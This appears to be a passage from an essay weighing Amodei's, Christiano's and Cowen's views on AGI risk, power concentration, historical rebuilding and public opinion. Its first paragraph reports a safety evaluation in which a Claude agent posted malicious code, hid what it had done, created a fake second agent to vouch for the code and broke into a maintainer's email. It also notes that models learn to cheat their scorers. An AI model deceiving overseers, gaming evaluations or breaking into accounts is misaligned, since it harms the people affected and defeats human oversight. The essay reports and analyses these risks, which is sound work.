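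Christiano's argument starts with how companies train AI models, rewarding them for high scores, which is not the same as helping people. More capable models also get better at cheating whoever does the scoring. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was trying to finish a task and may have had no interest in power, but that hardly matters to Christiano's argument, because people can be obstacles to almost any task.

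Amodei rejects the claim that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. He says it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He still sees a real risk that a model could develop strange and destructive behaviour. Christiano is less confident about remedies. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will help find a solution.

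Amodei and Christiano also disagree about slowing down, partly because they draw opposite conclusions from a shared fear of authoritarian countries. Amodei calls stopping, or even slowing substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because those countries would carry on. He would deny them advanced chips, which might give democracies a few extra years to be careful. Christiano thinks a company with weak security is developing AI for those countries as well, since they could steal it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they fix their security, which could take six to twelve months. Christiano admits that few people share this view. Anthropic's reported pause in training its next model suggests that some slowing is possible, at least for one company at a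 time.

Both men have ties to the industry, and Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But his advice is hard to dismiss as marketing, because following it would cost OpenAI money.

### Capture by a few

Amodei also worries about what a few very rich people could do with AI that works perfectly. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 per cent of American output in his day, which would be $600 billion now, and Elon Musk already has more. Amodei imagines that AI companies and the businesses around them could be worth $30 trillion. If one company accounted for a third of that, a founder who owned a tenth of the company would have $1 trillion, or more than 3 per cent of American output today.

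He argues that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for the whole population, and losing that need is also the central worry in the literature on gradual disempowerment. His remedies include progressive taxes, and he warns billionaires that if they oppose a good tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also wants more philanthropy, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But donors still decide who gets the money, so philanthropy spreads power much less than taxation does.

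### How past rebuilding went

Cowen worries mainly about competence. In London, he asked his hosts whether people today could rebuild the United Kingdom as well as earlier generations had built it. Two of his examples are more complicated than he suggests.

Baron Haussmann rebuilt Paris from 1853 to 1870 with the emperor's backing, adding boulevards, sewers, aqueducts and parks. By his own estimate he also displaced 350,000 people, and the city was still paying off the debts from the work in the 1920s. Later generations got most of the benefit, and many of the people who lost their homes had no vote that could have stopped him.

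Buffalo is a weaker example of bad rebuilding, because its economy was also declining. A new seaway let ships bypass its port from 1959, its steel industry shrank, and its population fell from 580,000 in 1950 to under 280,000 in 2020. Comparing old buildings with new ones is also unfair to recent architects, since people tend to demolish the ugly old ones and keep the beautiful ones. Still, some of the damage was deliberate. In 1950 a company demolished a Frank Lloyd Wright office building to make room for a truck stop that it never built. Planners also built an expressway through a tree-lined parkway, and New York State later planned to spend about $1 billion to cover less than a mile of the expressway.

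Cowen's preference for short constitutions has little support. The American constitution could be short partly because each state already had its own. It was also a second attempt, after the Articles of Confederation had failed within a decade, and it left slavery to be settled by a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions last about 19 years on average, and that more detailed ones tend to last longer. Chile's 2022 draft, which had 388 articles, is a better example for Cowen, but 62 per cent of voters rejected it and the old constitution stayed in force, so the failure did limited damage.

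Cowen leaves out the rebuilding of West Germany and Japan, which went from ruin in 1945 to stable democracy and rapid growth within about fifteen years. American officials drafted Japan's constitution in roughly a week, and the country went more than 75 years without amending it, so haste does not always lead to failure. Both countries had American troops and money, and some earlier experience of democracy to go back to. The blogger Richard D. North (2025), in *Dario Amodei’s dreamy liberalism*, points out that Germany, Italy and Spain all returned to the liberal democracy that their dictators had tried to extinguish. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him. East Germans started from the same ruins but had to copy the Soviet system, and millions of them left.

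Russia in the 1990s also had Western loans, advisers and a model to copy, but its transition went badly. After the government freed prices in January 1992, they rose about 26-fold in a year. Output fell by roughly 40 per cent by 1998, and men's life expectancy dropped by about six years between 1991 and 1994. Poland freed most of its prices just as suddenly in 1990, yet its output passed the 1989 level within about seven years, roughly a decade sooner than Russia's did. But Poland sold its largest companies much more slowly. Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares, which many sold cheaply, and then let a few bankers take over oil and metal companies in rigged auctions. One group paid about $310 million for 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos, which was worth billions within two years.

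| Case | Speed | Outside help | Model to copy | Chance to undo mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1853–70 | 17 years | Little | London, in part | Almost none for the old streets |
| Buffalo after 1945 | Decades | Federal money | Suburbs built for cars | Small and very expensive |
| United States, 1787 | Four months to draft | Little | The states' own constitutions | By amendment, with difficulty |
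| West Germany | Four years to a constitution | American troops and money | Its own earlier democracy | Good, since the constitution was meant to be provisional |
| Japan | A week to draft | American troops and money | Its own parliament and Western constitutions | By amendment, with difficulty |
| Poland in the 1990s | Fast on prices, slow on large companies | Debt relief | Western Europe | Fairly good |
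| Russia in the 1990s | Fast on both | Loans and advisers | The West, which few Russians had experienced | Poor once the companies were sold |

Seven cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that speed matters less than one might expect. Outside help and a model to copy seem to work best where people have some experience of what they are copying. The contrast between Poland and Russia suggests going slowest on the changes that are hardest to reverse, which are often transfers of valuable property.

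People rebuilding after AGI would lack two of these advantages. No country has yet run an economy in which machines do most of the mental work, so nobody has a model to copy. America could help Germany and Japan because its own institutions were intact, whereas AI would strain every country's institutions at about the same time. AI could give advice, but the companies that make it have an interest in the outcome. That leaves reversibility as the advantage people can most easily create. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, for example by making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. West Germany's constitution is an encouraging precedent. It was meant to last only until reunification, but the country then chose to keep it. But whoever gains from a temporary rule will lobby hard each time it comes up for renewal.

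### Agnostic, worried and hopeful

Cowen describes himself as agnostic and says that an agnostic ought to be worried, but he still thinks strong AI is likely to do more good than harm. The worry fits with the agnosticism because he thinks life is fairly good at present, so a large change in an unknown direction could easily make it worse. Someone with a comfortable house would have similar reason to be nervous about having it swapped for one picked at random.

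His hope is harder to reconcile with agnosticism, since someone with no idea how things will go can't also say that good is likelier than bad. The best explanation is that the two apply to different questions. He recommends agnosticism when he predicts that AI maniacs will push aside the elite who now run business and politics, but he expects AI as a whole to do more good than harm. He could reasonably be unsure who will hold power while expecting cheaper knowledge and longer lives.

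However, AI can be a bad bet even if it will probably make life better. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of improving life by 10 units and a 10 per cent chance of worsening it by 15. The average is a gain of 7.5. If the bad outcome is instead a permanent loss of human control, counted as a loss of 200, the average becomes a loss of 11, even though a good outcome is still 90 per cent likely. In London, Cowen did not discuss an AI takeover, so his optimism depends on an assumption that he did not defend there.

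Other optimists make their hopes conditional. The internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox (2026), in *Time to write our own rules*, told Cambridge students that she was optimistic about what the next fifty years could bring, but much less so if people let things take their course. Powis (2026), in *Return from Erewhon*, similarly calls for preparation rather than offering reassurance, and says that keeping the future centred on people is up to us. Conditional optimism is easier to defend than Cowen's forecast but predicts less, since its supporters could attribute any disaster to people's failure to act.

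### What the public expects

More Americans lean toward pessimism than optimism. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In an earlier Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts know more about AI, but they also tend to earn their living from it, which may make them more optimistic.

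Those surveys came before most of the advances of 2026, and newer evidence does not suggest that Americans have become less worried. Anthropic's survey found widespread fear of job losses, and Teslo reports a poll suggesting that Americans are now more hostile to new data centres than to new nuclear power plants. She thinks that complaints about water and electricity partly stand in for a deeper fear of becoming unnecessary. Amodei also considers the worry about water misplaced. But people who live beside a planned data centre may simply object to the noise, and a poll cannot easily separate that objection from a fear of becoming unnecessary.

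Attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. In Pew's survey of 25 countries in 2025, only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited. South Korea has very few births and, according to Humm, more than 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, so people there may see machines as a way to fill empty jobs. But Indians, whose workforce is young and growing, were nearly as relaxed, so a shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation.

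### Facts, values and control

Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about facts that time will settle. Amodei thinks that economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible, while Cowen forecasts 2.5 per cent for the United States. They also disagree about how quickly AI can cure diseases. Within ten years of powerful AI's arrival, statistics on output and deaths should show who was closer. Whether displaced workers find decent jobs is also a factual question, though a government that waited for a clear answer might act too late.

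Better statistics would not settle disagreements about values. Teslo objects that cures could not make up for people losing their role, while Amodei thinks society should learn to separate people's worth from the economic value they produce. Two people could agree on how many patients AI would save and how many jobs it would end, and still disagree about whether to welcome it. People judging Haussmann's rebuilding of Paris must likewise weigh the families he evicted against everyone who has enjoyed the city since.

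Disagreement about control involves both facts and values, and it affects the other disagreements because people can choose a tax system or a constitution only while they are in charge. Suppose that delaying powerful AI by a year would postpone a cure for cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year worldwide. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of a takeover by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. If AI could also prevent the other 50 million or so deaths each year, the delay would have to cut the risk by about three-quarters of a point. Both figures are far below Christiano's 10 per cent, and counting future generations would make them smaller still. The calculation favours a delay only if it would make a takeover less likely, and Amodei objects that authoritarian countries would use the time to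 catch up.
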